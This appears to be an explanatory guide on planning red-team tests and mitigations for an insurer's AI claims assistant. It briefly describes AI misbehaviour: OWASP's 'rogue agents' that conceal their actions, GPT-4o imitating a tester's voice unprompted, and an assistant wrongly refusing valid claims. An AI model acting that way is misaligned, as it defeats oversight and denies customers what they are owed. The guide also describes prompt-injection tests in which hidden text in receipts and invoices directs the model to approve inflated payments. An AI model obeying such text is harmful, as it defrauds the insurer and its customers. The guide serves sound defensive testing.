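The claims assistant needs both OWASP's general list and its separate list for agents. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) explains that the general list covers a model as one component of an application, while the agent list applies once the model has tools and memory and affects other systems.

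*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes ten risks for AI agents. Outsiders may hijack an agent's goal, get it to misuse its tools, exploit its identity and privileges, tamper with its supply chain, make it run unexpected code or poison its memory. Agents may also accept forged messages from one another, pass on errors that grow as they spread, or persuade people to approve harmful actions. The tenth risk is "rogue agents", which conceal what they do or act on their own initiative. The article calls these risks "not theoretical", but it names a specific incident for only six of the ten.

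OWASP's 2025 guide groups its test items into four phases:

- Model: testers examine the language model alone for bias, toxic output, leaked training data and willingness to help with cyberattacks.
- Implementation: they try to get past filters and access controls, and to corrupt the documents that the model retrieves.
- System: they look for ordinary software flaws, unsafe components from suppliers and ways to run up costs.
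- Runtime: they study the system in use, including whether staff trust it too much and whether anyone can trace an action back to its cause.

The insurer rents its model, so it will probably do less in the model phase. It should still test for bias itself, since the developer is unlikely to have tried the model on travel claims in several languages.

### What each list leaves out

In the table below, "yes" means a list has an entry for the problem, and "partly" means a broader entry touches on it. The last column gives the phases of OWASP's guide that include a relevant test.

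| Problem | NIST | OWASP, language-model applications | OWASP, agents | OWASP, 2025 test lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Model, runtime |
| Leaked personal data | Yes | Yes | Partly | Model |
| Confident false answers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Runtime |
| Worse results for some groups | Yes | No | No | Model |
| Hateful content | Yes | No | No | Model |
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | No | No | Not by name |
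| Copyright violations | Yes | No | No | Model |
| Harmful actions through tools | No | Yes | Yes | Implementation, runtime |
| Corrupted memory | No | Partly | Yes | Runtime |
| Runaway costs | No | Yes | No | System, runtime |
| Excessive trust by users or staff | Yes | Partly | Yes | Runtime |
| Environmental damage | Yes | No | No | No |

NIST's taxonomy is weakest on agents, and OWASP's two ranked lists are weakest on social harms. An assistant that insults bereaved customers could pass a test for every item on either OWASP list. The 2025 guide has the widest range of tests, but most of its items name a topic without giving prompts or pass marks. OWASP describes them as a concise list of techniques and invites readers to choose and adapt the relevant ones.

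None of the lists has an entry for wrongly refusing a valid request. A team could use the bias items to catch an assistant that refuses more claims from people writing in a second language, but not one that wrongly refuses claims at the same rate for everyone. The lists also can't include problems specific to one business, such as someone getting around a 500-euro limit with two payments of 450 euros.

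### Turning items into tests

For the claims assistant, three of the items could become these tests:

The 2026 entry on prompt injection includes instructions hidden in images. To test for this, testers photograph 20 receipts for 180 euros each, then make a second set with small print telling the model to approve 480 euros. They submit each photograph ten times to a copy of the assistant. The attack succeeds if the payment tool receives a request for more than 180 euros. Testers use the unaltered receipts to measure how often the model misreads the amount without an attack. If all 200 attempts with altered photographs fail, the attack's true success rate could still be about 1.5%.

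**Hidden context exposure.** Developers should assume that outsiders can discover a model's hidden instructions, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP. If the insurer accepts this, it learns little from testing whether the assistant reveals them. It should give the instructions to one group of testers, withhold them from another, and ask both to try to get invalid claims paid. If the informed group does much better, the insurer is relying too heavily on secrecy.

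**Exploitation of human trust.** Claims handlers review 40 large claims as usual, with the assistant's summaries and the original attachments. In ten, a fluent summary omits a contradiction between the medical certificate and the travel dates. The handlers know a test may take place but not which claims are part of it. The insurer decides beforehand how many of the ten they may approve before it has to change the review process.

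The insurer can also strike out three items:

- Insecure communication between agents, because there is only one agent.
- Obscene or abusive imagery, because the assistant can write text but can't generate pictures.
- Power consumption patterns, an item in the 2025 guide about learning secrets from a computer's use of electricity. The insurer has no access to the model developer's machines, although it can ask what the developer has tested.

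The insurer should write the fact that justifies each deletion beside it. Then, if the insurer later adds a second agent to check payments, somebody can see that the first item now applies.

### Do checklists narrow discovery?

Critics of checklists worry that they stop testers from finding anything new. The argument goes like this:

1. A checklist contains only risks that its writers had thought of.
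2. Some serious failures are not among them.
3. Testers with a checklist spend most of their time on its items.
4. Without the checklist, they would have used that time in ways that uncovered more of the unlisted failures.
5. A checklist therefore makes a team less likely to discover unlisted failures.

Checklists mostly catch failures that someone has already imagined, but a broad item can also catch one that nobody imagined in detail. For example, "sensitive information disclosure" applies however the information gets out. OWASP's guide also includes the item "evaluating unknown vulnerabilities", which reminds a team to look for unexpected failures but gives no guidance on where to look.

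GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices in speech mode illustrates the second premise well. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a recording in which the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and continues in a voice similar to the tester's. A list written beforehand might well have included voice imitation, since criminals were already using cloned voices for fraud. But a tester working from that item would probably have asked the model to imitate someone, whereas in the recording it did so without being asked.

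OpenAI described such cases as rare. It restricted the model to preset voices and added a classifier to detect when the output departs from them. One team's exploration can improve other teams' checklists, since any developer of a speech model can now add unprompted voice imitation to theirs.

The third premise depends on how managers use the list. If they judge testers by the number of items completed, few testers will spend a day on a strange reply that fits no item. This problem is much smaller if the list is only one part of the plan.

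The fourth premise is the weakest, because testers without a list don't necessarily explore widely. Weidinger and colleagues warned that such testers drift towards familiar weaknesses. In their comparison, dialogues about advice were rare even among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had looser instructions than STAR's testers. The datasets differ in other ways, but they don't suggest that removing instructions would have helped.

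The argument is therefore a good reason to set aside time for exploration, but not to abandon checklists. Microsoft's approach of building and extending the list through open-ended testing addresses most of the problem. Testers explore before they have seen anyone's categories, then use the list to make sure they don't neglect the dull ones.

Larry Maccherone, a software executive interviewed by ReversingLabs, raises a different objection, that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it varies slightly on every run. He would instead put the effort into detecting failures quickly and helping the system adapt.

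Passing a test doesn't guarantee that a model's next answer will be right, but much of the claims assistant is ordinary software. If the payment tool's code rejects every transfer above 500 euros, testers can verify that rule with a short list of cases, including exactly 500 euros, one cent more and an amount in another currency. They should rerun the list whenever someone changes the code.

### Evidence from surgery and AI companies

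The best-known evidence for checklists comes from surgery. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced a 19-item checklist at hospitals in eight cities worldwide. Staff paused before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. They checked details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site and the sponge count.

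The researchers compared 3,733 patients treated before hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements at the same time could explain part of the fall.

Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found a much smaller effect. They compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit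 is possible, but an effect as large as the one in the eight-city study is very unlikely in Ontario.

One possible reason is that fewer patients in Ontario were dying to begin with. Another is that staff may have completed the form without pausing to check. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but those figures don't measure how carefully they went through the items.

These results are most relevant to lists of process steps. Before every exercise, the insurer's testers should confirm that the payment tool can't send real money, that the mailboxes belong to dummy customers and that they know whom to call if something goes wrong. Like the items on a surgical checklist, these points have clear answers, but busy people can forget to check them. Ontario's experience also shows regulators and managers that requiring completed checklists may produce the paperwork without the benefit.

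The surgical evidence is much less relevant to lists of AI risks. A nurse can count the sponges and know that the item is complete, but no single observation can show that testing for prompt injection is complete. Attackers also look for new ways around the checks, a problem that a sponge count doesn't face. And hospitals can compare deaths before and after a change, whereas the insurer may never learn about a weakness that its testers missed.

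For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fairness work at these companies often depended on a few committed individuals and had no regular process. The researchers concluded that a checklist could make the work more formal and strengthen the position of those individuals, but that companies might misuse one that didn't fit practitioners' needs.

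The study didn't measure whether the checklist made any product fairer. Its findings do suggest that a checklist can help employees get their concerns addressed, apart from any help it gives their memory. A claims handler who worries that customers are being wrongly refused may struggle to get a meeting in the week before launch. If the insurer requires a result for that checklist item before release, she no longer has to persuade a busy manager to look into it.

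## Planning mitigations before the tests begin

A required test result can bring a claims handler's worry to a manager's attention, but it doesn't give anyone the time or money to fix the problem. A test loses its value if nobody can act on the result, so the travel insurer needs to decide during scoping what it could do about each risk and who would do it.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that an organisation needs a process for tracking findings, ranking them, mitigating them and checking that the fixes cause no new problems. Without one, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They don't expect an organisation to address every risk, since it also benefits from knowing how its system could fail. At Microsoft, product teams make the fixes, so scoping needs to involve them as well as the testers.

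Planned mitigations also affect the tests. If the insurer intends to rely on a filter, testers need a way to switch it off. Engineers can easily add a switch while they prepare the test environment, but adding one halfway through the exercise could mean repeating work.

### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

The OWASP AI Exchange lists four ways to treat a risk:

- Avoid it by changing the plan. The insurer could send all medical claims to its human claims handlers.
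- Reduce its likelihood or severity. A filter for hidden text makes a successful attack less likely, and a payment limit makes one less expensive.
- Transfer it to someone else. The insurer could buy its own cover against fraud.
- Accept it and bear any loss. The insurer might do this if the assistant occasionally answers a simple question twice.

Transferring a risk often moves the cost without preventing the harm. If the assistant reveals a customer's diagnosis to her employer, a cyber insurance policy may pay the insurer's legal bills, but her employer still knows about her illness.

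Accepting a risk is harder to justify when someone else bears the loss, as customers do with wrongful refusals. The AI Exchange recommends accepting a risk when treating it would cost more than the harm it could do. The insurer should count its customers' losses as part of that harm.

The insurer also depends on the company that developed its language model. The AI Exchange advises customers to ask a supplier how it handles the risks it is responsible for. If the answer remains unclear, the customer can accept the risk, add its own protection or avoid the supplier. The insurer should ask early, because a supplier may take weeks to reply.

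### Two rows of a risk register

A risk register is a list of an organisation's known risks and what it is doing about them. The AI Exchange suggests recording each risk's severity, treatment plan, owner and status. For a red-teaming exercise, the insurer also needs to link each risk to a test and to a decision about the result. Here are two of its scenarios:

| Field | The forwarded invoice | The refused customer |
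|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A fake travel agency hides instructions in an invoice, and the assistant pays the agency | The assistant refuses a valid claim from a customer writing in a second language |
| Existing control | A filter for hidden text and a 500-euro limit | Customers can ask for a human review |
| Planned mitigation | A 100-euro limit per claim for payments to new accounts, and a better filter | The assistant asks for clarification before it refuses |
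| Owner | The head of payments | The head of claims |
| Test | 300 invoices with different hidden instructions | 300 valid claims, each in fluent and second-language wording |
| Acceptance threshold | At most 8 payments to the agency | At most 9 wrongful refusals in either set |
| Fallback | Claims handlers approve every payment to a new account | Claims handlers check every refusal before the customer receives it |

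The owner should be a person who can order the fix and pay for it. If the owner is listed as "AI team", everyone on the team may assume that someone else is handling the problem. The acceptance threshold, fixed in advance, is the worst test result at which the assistant may launch unchanged. The fallback is what the insurer will do if the result is worse than that, so staff should be able to start it the same day.

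The insurer's engineers might first suggest a better filter for the forwarded invoice. Suppose the attack currently works 4% of the time and the new filter would halve that. A lower payment limit would do more:

| Protection | Success rate | Most the agency can get | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current filter and limit | 4% | 500 euros | 20 euros |
| Better filter | 2% | 500 euros | 10 euros |
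| Lower limit | 4% | 100 euros | 4 euros |
| Both | 2% | 100 euros | 2 euros |

The lower limit is also more dependable than the new filter, because if the fake agency finds wording that gets past the filter, it still can't get more than 100 euros per claim. The payment tool has to enforce this limit in its own code, because a model that follows an attacker's instructions may ignore a limit in its standing instructions. The limit must also apply to the total paid on a claim, or the assistant could make five payments of 100 euros.

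Having a claims handler check every payment to a new account would probably cost the insurer more than it saves. Suppose 100 customers a month ask for such a payment, half of them claim more than 100 euros, and each check takes six minutes. Checking only the claims above the 100-euro limit takes five hours of staff time a month, while checking every payment would take ten. If the insurer expects 40 malicious invoices a month, the loss with both protections is 80 euros, so the extra five hours could save at most that amount.

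The filter may still be worth adding. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a weakness can need more than one mitigation. They describe a video-processing application with an outdated component, which the developers updated and isolated from the network. If someone finds a flaw in the new version, the isolation should still limit the damage.

### Testing with and without the mitigation

Microsoft recommends testing both the language model and the finished application before and after mitigations are in place. The insurer can't remove the safety training from a model it rents, but it can switch off its own filter. Testers can then send the same invoice with the filter off and on:

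| Filter off | Filter on | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The attack works | The attack fails | The filter probably stops this attack |
| The attack works | The attack works | The insurer needs another protection |
| The attack fails | The attack fails | Something else stops the attack, so the insurer has no evidence about the filter |
| The attack fails | The attack works | The result varied by chance, or the filter created a new weakness |

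A filter could create a weakness if, for example, it removes a document's formatting and the model then reads text that the converter used to skip.

One attempt each way isn't enough, and even 300 may be too few to measure the filter's effect. If 12 of 300 attacks work with the filter off and 6 of 300 work with it on, the filter seems to halve the success rate, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Testers would learn more by taking the 12 invoices that worked and sending each one another 25 times with the filter off and 25 times with it on. This would measure the filter's effect on those 12 invoices, but not the success rate for malicious invoices in general.

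The insurer can also use the results without the filter to see what would happen if the filter failed. The acceptance threshold applies to the results with every protection switched on. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends running these tests with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live system. Microsoft asks teams to report which version they tested, so that nobody mistakes a result from the bare model for one from the product.

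Testers should check the payment limit separately by sending requests straight to the payment tool. If they test only through the model, the model may refuse every malicious invoice, and they won't notice if the limit is broken. The AI Exchange also recommends checking that protections work in normal use before attacking them. The payment tool should pay 99 euros to a new account and hold a payment of 101. If it pays both, testing whether an attacker can defeat the limit is pointless.

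### An acceptance threshold for results that vary

An ordinary software rule should give the same result every time, so one failure is enough to reject it. A language model needs a threshold based on how often it fails, and the AI Exchange recommends that testers report rates rather than a single pass or fail.

If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. That figure comes from a short calculation.

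Call the true rate p and the number of attempts n. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So −np ≈ −3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what the insurer had reason to believe before the test.

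The insurer can use this bound to estimate its losses. If 40 of its 40,000 monthly conversations contain a malicious invoice, a 1% success rate means an average of 0.4 successful attacks a month, or about one every eleven weeks. With a limit of 500 euros, the expected loss is 200 euros a month.

If the insurer were willing to accept that loss, it would have to require no successes in 300 attempts under the old limit. Under the new 100-euro limit, it could accept a success rate of 5%, because 40 × 0.05 × 100 is also 200 euros. The register allows eight successes in 300 attempts because eight give a 95% upper bound just under 5%, while nine give one just over.

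The insurer should also check whether a good system is likely to pass. If both protections are in place and the true attack success rate is 2%, the assistant has about an 85% chance of eight or fewer failures. With the old limit and a threshold of zero, the same assistant would almost certainly fail.

The threshold for wrongful refusals is nine in 300 valid claims, or 3%, but a system that wrongly refuses nine claims in the test could have a true rate of about 5%. If the head of claims considers 5% unacceptable, she needs a lower threshold or a larger test.

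The loss also depends on the number of attacks, which testers can't measure before launch. If fraudsters hear that the attack works and send 4,000 invoices a month instead of 40, a 1% success rate costs the insurer 20,000 euros a month at the old limit. The insurer could limit the loss by capping the total that the assistant may pay to new accounts each day without approval.

### Attackers who keep trying

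If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's new manual includes a metric called pass@k, which usually means the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@k is more useful than the single-attempt success rate when one success would do serious damage.

The real chance may be higher because attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts aren't independent. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, and learns enough from the assistant's replies to find wording that works 10% of the time. If he uses that wording for the other 80 attempts, his chance of at least one success is over 99.9%.

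Testers can also break the independence assumption by reusing invoices. Suppose they write ten and send each one 30 times. In the extreme case, each invoice either always works or never does, so the repeats add no information. If all ten fail, the upper bound is about 26%, not the 1% that 300 independent failures would give. The register therefore specifies 300 different invoices, and the testers should vary the method as well as the wording.

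Even 300 different invoices reflect what testers thought of rather than what fraudsters will send. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it, so a determined attacker might find an invoice that works nearly every time. The AI Exchange tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in the test, and not to dismiss a serious outcome just because it seldom occurred.

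A measured rate still helps estimate how much effort an attack takes. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the goal of security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. At a 2% success rate, an attempt earns the fake agency 10 euros on average with the old limit and 2 euros with the new one. If preparing an invoice and getting a customer to forward it costs 5 euros, the lower limit makes the attack unprofitable.

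Monitoring can also reduce the number of attempts. If each fake invoice has a 1% chance of succeeding and staff block a fake agency after three suspicious ones, the agency has only about a 3% chance of at least one success. It may come back under another name, so testers should find out how quickly staff notice and whether they recognise the same attack from a new sender. The AI Exchange lets a team accept a successful attack that triggers an alert, provided the response is fast enough to limit the harm, which it might not be for an instant bank transfer.

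### When a mitigation does harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that mitigations can introduce new risks. For example, a mitigation can protect one part of a business by overloading another.

Suppose the assistant fails its test for wrongful refusals, and the insurer uses the fallback of having claims handlers check every refusal. If there are 2,000 refusals a month and each takes six minutes to check, the handlers have 200 more hours of work a month. Without extra staff, they will have less time for the large claims in their queue. Suppose 30 of those large claims each month are fraudulent, for 1,000 euros each. If the handlers used to miss 5% of them and now miss 20%, the insurer loses another 4,500 euros a month.

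The fallback can still be a good idea, since customers who were wrongly refused get their money, but the insurer should include the extra staff in its cost. Testers should also put some false claims in the human queue during a busy week. The AI Exchange recommends testing whether tired or hurried reviewers approve things they would normally stop.

A filter can also make the product refuse honest customers. Suppose the better filter catches half of the 40 malicious invoices each month and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. It flags 20 attacks and about 400 honest conversations, so about 95% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. If the assistant refuses everyone it flags, and only 40 of those honest customers have a valid claim for 180 euros each, they lose 7,200 euros a month in total, while the filter saves the insurer only 400 euros, even with the old payment limit.

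The insurer should therefore set two thresholds for the filter, one for attacks that get through and one for honest documents that it flags. The AI Exchange calls tests with honest inputs "positive testing". Testers need to use the same filter settings for both kinds of test, because otherwise the filter could pass the attack tests by blocking everything and the positive tests by blocking nothing. The insurer could also send flagged documents to a claims handler instead of refusing them, if it has enough handlers.

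### Pressure after a bad result

Suppose the testers count 11 payments to the fake agency, three more than the threshold allows, and the launch is on Monday. The product manager points out that the upper bound is now about 6%, so the expected loss is up to 240 euros a month instead of 200. He asks whether the insurer should delay the launch over an extra 40 euros a month.

He has a point, because the figure of 200 euros was only a judgement. The insurer might well have chosen 250 if someone had suggested it in the planning meeting. But after a bad result, almost any threshold can look arbitrary, and the next manager can make the same argument about 12 payments. Developers of frontier models can face similar pressure over a release, with much more at stake.

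The insurer should allow changes to a threshold but make them harder after a test. Someone with no stake in the launch date should decide whether to approve a change, and the final report should include the old threshold and the reason for changing it. A good reason might be that several attacks used a type of document that the live mailbox rejects. The decision-maker should ask whether the team would also have excluded those attacks if they had failed.

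People can also relax a threshold without changing the number, by rerunning a test until the system passes. A system with a 5% chance of passing a test has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. The team should therefore count every run, unless engineers have changed the system in between. After a change, testers need new invoices as well as the old ones, since the engineers may have fixed only the examples they saw.

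A fallback that takes little staff time removes much of the pressure. The insurer could launch on Monday with claims handlers approving every payment to a new account, which would take ten hours a month. This would give the engineers time to improve the filter without delaying the product manager's launch.

### Does early planning anchor the testers?

One objection to this planning is that it may steer testers toward the problems the insurer already expects. If testers know that the insurer is worried about hidden text and plans to buy a better filter, they may spend their time attacking the filter. They may also avoid problems that have no owner or budget, because reporting them would be awkward.

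This is a good reason to withhold the register from some testers at first. Microsoft's open-ended first round is consistent with this, since it comes before the team builds its mitigations. The insurer could give testers the assistant, their accounts and the limits on what they may do, but not the list of planned fixes. In later rounds, testers would need the register because they can't measure a filter properly without knowing that it exists.

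Delaying the planning itself would do more harm. The first round might uncover a way to get the assistant to change a customer's bank details, and without a budget or an available engineer, the insurer could do little about it. The insurer should leave perhaps a quarter of the engineering time unassigned for weaknesses that nobody predicted. Having that time free also makes it less awkward for testers to report them.

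### From findings to fixes

The best available figures on how many weaknesses companies fix come from a vendor, so they call for some caution. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests that Cobalt, a company that sells them, ran at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. It also includes a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners.

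| Vendor data from Cobalt's penetration tests | All tests | AI and language-model tests |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rated high risk | 12% | 32% |
| High-risk findings fixed | 86% at the typical organisation | 38%, up from 21% a year earlier |

No other type of test had a lower rate of fixing high-risk findings. The data don't show why, but companies may depend on a model developer for the fix or not know how to correct a weakness in a model. The two figures in the bottom row may not be directly comparable, because one describes a typical organisation and the other a type of test.

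Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* gave a rate of 69% for serious findings of all kinds in the previous year. The increase to 86% may be partly due to a different calculation method. Cobalt's customers may also differ from other companies, and penetration tests wouldn't normally reveal problems like wrongful refusals.

Companies differ even more in how fast they fix findings than in the share they fix. The fastest teams fix half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days. In the survey, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. The insurer's managers should therefore check the status of each fix in the register rather than rely on a general impression of progress.

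Steps 11 to 15 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's method lead from test results to fixes. If the analysis in step 11 turns up anything critical and urgent, the attack planner tells the departments involved immediately. The attack planner's report in step 12 covers only what happened. In step 13, the system's manager writes a final report that considers the effect on the business and the likelihood of a successful attack. The manager then ranks the improvements by urgency and risk in step 14 and gets executives to approve the plan. In step 15, the executives review progress while staff check settings and documents.

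Keeping the factual report separate from the business judgement makes it harder for a manager to play down a bad result. But the person who judges the result's importance in step 13 is also responsible for the system, so executives should read both reports.

The improvement plan can include emergency, interim and permanent measures. After the 11 payments to the fake agency, the insurer could require claims handlers to approve every payment to a new account, starting that evening. It could return to the 100-euro limit once the better filter passes a new test. Later, it could have the payment tool check with the bank that each new account belongs to the customer.

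The institute also distinguishes measures that prevent an attack from those that detect or respond to it, and it recommends considering changes to how people work. For the insurer, that could mean a weekly check for new accounts that receive payments for several customers, and a phone number that claims handlers can call to stop a transfer. If the insurer discussed these options during scoping, the head of payments can start on them without first finding a budget.

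## Scoping from product idea to retirement

Leaving a feature out is also a mitigation, and it is easiest before anyone has built the feature. Majumdar and colleagues complain that many AI companies test only what they have already built, although red teaming began partly as a way to challenge a plan before anyone approved it. At the planning stage, testers have nothing to attack, but a team can still question whether the product should exist, what it should be allowed to do and whose data it uses.

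### Before anyone builds the product

The travel insurer could first ask whether it needs AI. For delayed baggage, a web form could collect the flight number, the length of the delay and the amount claimed. Ordinary software could then apply the policy's rules, and it would not follow any instructions hidden in a receipt. An employee could check how many of 200 past claims would fit this form. If most would, the claims assistant only needs to handle the rest.

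Majumdar and colleagues also want a project's stakeholders to state what the system must never do. The insurer might write "never tell anyone about another person's illness". It might then ask why the assistant should see medical records when handling a lost suitcase, and decide to keep them in a separate store that opens only for medical claims.

A pre-mortem is a quick way to find more of these problems. Participants imagine that the product has already failed, and each privately writes down why. They then read out their reasons and decide which to act on. People who hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan may find it easier to explain a failure that everyone is imagining.

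Suppose the insurer had held a pre-mortem when the claims assistant was still a two-page proposal. The organiser tells four colleagues that it is two years later and the insurer has switched the assistant off. After ten minutes, they have these explanations:

- Complaints officer: a customer's former husband quoted her policy number, and the assistant told him about her treatment.
- Claims handler: the assistant refused valid claims, and customers didn't appeal because they assumed it had applied the rules correctly.
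- Engineer: the model's developer withdrew the version we had tested, and we had no time to test the next one.
- Fraud investigator: people forged receipts for just under 500 euros, and the assistant paid them all.

The first explanation leads to two design changes. The mail software will send every reply to the address on the customer's record, whoever wrote in, and the assistant will open only one record per conversation. If the former husband writes in, the reply will go to the customer instead and alert her that somebody else has written in.

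The second lets the assistant approve a claim or pass it to a claims handler, but not refuse one. Like the fallback of checking every refusal, this takes about 200 hours of staff time a month, which is more than one full-time job. At the proposal stage, the insurer can decide whether the product is still worth building with that extra work, but a week before launch it would have nobody in place to do it.

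The engineer's explanation leads to a contract clause about notice, and the fraud investigator's becomes a risk scenario for the testers. However, a pre-mortem produces plausible stories without estimating how likely they are, and colleagues may share the same blind spots. Majumdar and colleagues recommend holding a pre-mortem before development starts but offer no evidence about how well it works.

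An impact assessment is slower and more systematic. It is a written account of how a system could help or harm people, including those who never use it. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives guidance on these assessments, with separate headings for unintended uses, languages, people the system affects directly, other interested parties and foreseeable misuse. For the claims assistant, the heading on languages should prompt thought about customers who write in a second language. The one on other interested parties should bring up the travelling companion whose diagnosis appears on a customer's medical certificate.

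CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a law firm's guide to the standard, suggests combining the impact assessment with privacy and security assessments where they overlap. It also describes a short first check to decide whether a system needs a full assessment. The insurer's annual leave chatbot probably doesn't need one, but an assistant that reads medical certificates does.

### Are early fixes much cheaper?

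People often justify early work by saying that late fixes cost up to 100 times as much. In a popular version of this claim, an error costs 1 unit to correct during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. In *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit traced these figures to 1981 course notes for an internal IBM training programme. Any project data behind them would be at least that old, and nobody has produced it.

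*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence. It traced nearly every citation for the claim to a 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, or to related work. One later report listed nine supposed studies of the cost of errors, but only one used real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

Menzies and colleagues then analysed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time in minutes. For each defect, they divided the time spent on the review or test that removed it by the number of defects removed there. The medians came out like this:

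| Where the error arose | Minutes at the first review | Minutes in integration testing | Minutes in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Only the planning errors that developers found during unit testing clearly increased, by a factor of three.

The data stop before delivery, so they don't cover fixes made once customers are using the product. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported huge increases even before delivery, and these projects had none. All 171 projects also followed the same disciplined method, with frequent reviews, and most were small, so large projects may be different. Toshiba and IBM staff have reported ratios above 100 for their large projects but haven't published the data.

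*I ****ing hate Science* (2021), from the software newsletter Computer Things, accepts that the famous IBM study doesn't exist but tentatively concludes that some late fixes do cost more. It cites an analysis in which the slowest bugs to fix were problems such as features interfering with one another, which a team can catch more easily in the design than in the code.

There is little evidence on whether fixing problems early saves time or money in AI systems. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2023) found no significant difference in fixing time between machine-learning bugs and other bugs in the same systems, but it didn't compare early fixes with late ones. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026), a position paper about labelling data for AI, gives three conditions for early checks to save money: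 errors spread to later stages, finding them late means more rework, and they can be detected early. It argues that labelling plausibly meets all three, but accepts that nobody has yet compared the costs of early and late checks.

Starting safety measures earlier in training doesn't always make a model safer. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested different starting points within pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training. Models that generated text in an ordinary way were most robust when the measures started 20% or 60% of the way through, but with another generation method, starting at the beginning worked best. The study measured robustness, not cost.

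The insurer can use the three conditions to decide what to settle early. Other software will depend on where replies go and which records the assistant can open, so changing either later means rework. The 500-euro limit is one number in the payment tool, and changing it should take about the same time whenever it is done.

The insurer also has a reason to start early, however little a fix costs. It estimated that wrongful refusals would cost customers 72,000 euros a year, or about 6,000 euros for each month the problem stays in the live product.

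### The seven stages

Majumdar and colleagues divide an AI system's life into seven stages and suggest questions for a red team at each. The table adapts these questions to the claims assistant. For each stage, it also lists the evidence the insurer would have by then and the cheapest mitigation likely to still be available.

| Stage | Scoping question | Evidence available | Cheapest mitigation still open |
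|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Does this job need AI, and what must the product never do? | Past claims, complaints and fraud cases | Drop the product or a feature |
| Design | How could the parts fail together, and would anyone notice? | Diagrams and mock-ups | Move a decision from the model to ordinary code |
| Data | Whose data does it use, and who is missing? | Sample documents and access rules | Leave out a data field |
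| Development | Could someone tamper with the code or with a supplier's component? | Working parts and a list of components | Replace a component or remove a permission |
| Deployment | What happens when a service fails or users do something odd? | Tests of the whole system and a small trial | Release it to fewer customers |
| Maintenance | Is it getting worse, and for whom? | Live results, complaints and incidents | Return to an earlier version |
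| Retirement | What data remain, and who still relies on the system? | Lists of stored data and connected systems | Delete data and redirect the mailbox |

At the design stage, the insurer should decide what the assistant will record. If the assistant doesn't save the policy passages it relied on for each decision, nobody can work out six months later why it made that decision. Majumdar and colleagues recommend building in monitoring from the start.

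They also warn that harmless pieces of data can become risky in combination. For example, a burglar who has both a customer's home address and travel dates knows when the house will be empty. The insurer pays claims by bank transfer, so it could leave the address out of the record it gives the model.

For deployment, the team should plan for several problems happening at once. If snow closes a large airport, thousands of customers may write in while the model developer's service is overloaded. The assistant should then acknowledge each email and put the claim in the human queue. Engineers have to build that behaviour beforehand, which is why Majumdar and colleagues want teams to examine deployment during inception and development as well.

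Problems during maintenance can be gradual. Suppose an airline changes the layout of its delay notices and the converter starts to misread the dates. The airline's passengers make 5% of claims, and the assistant now fails to approve 23% of their valid claims, up from 3%. Across all customers, the figure rises only from 3% to 4%, so staff may not notice unless they compare airlines. The usual technical measurements, such as response time, won't change.

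Retirement is easy to forget because it involves no launch. Customers will keep writing to the address printed on their old policies, and medical certificates may stay in backups for years. The insurer should give whoever builds the successor a record of the attacks that succeeded, with customers' documents removed.

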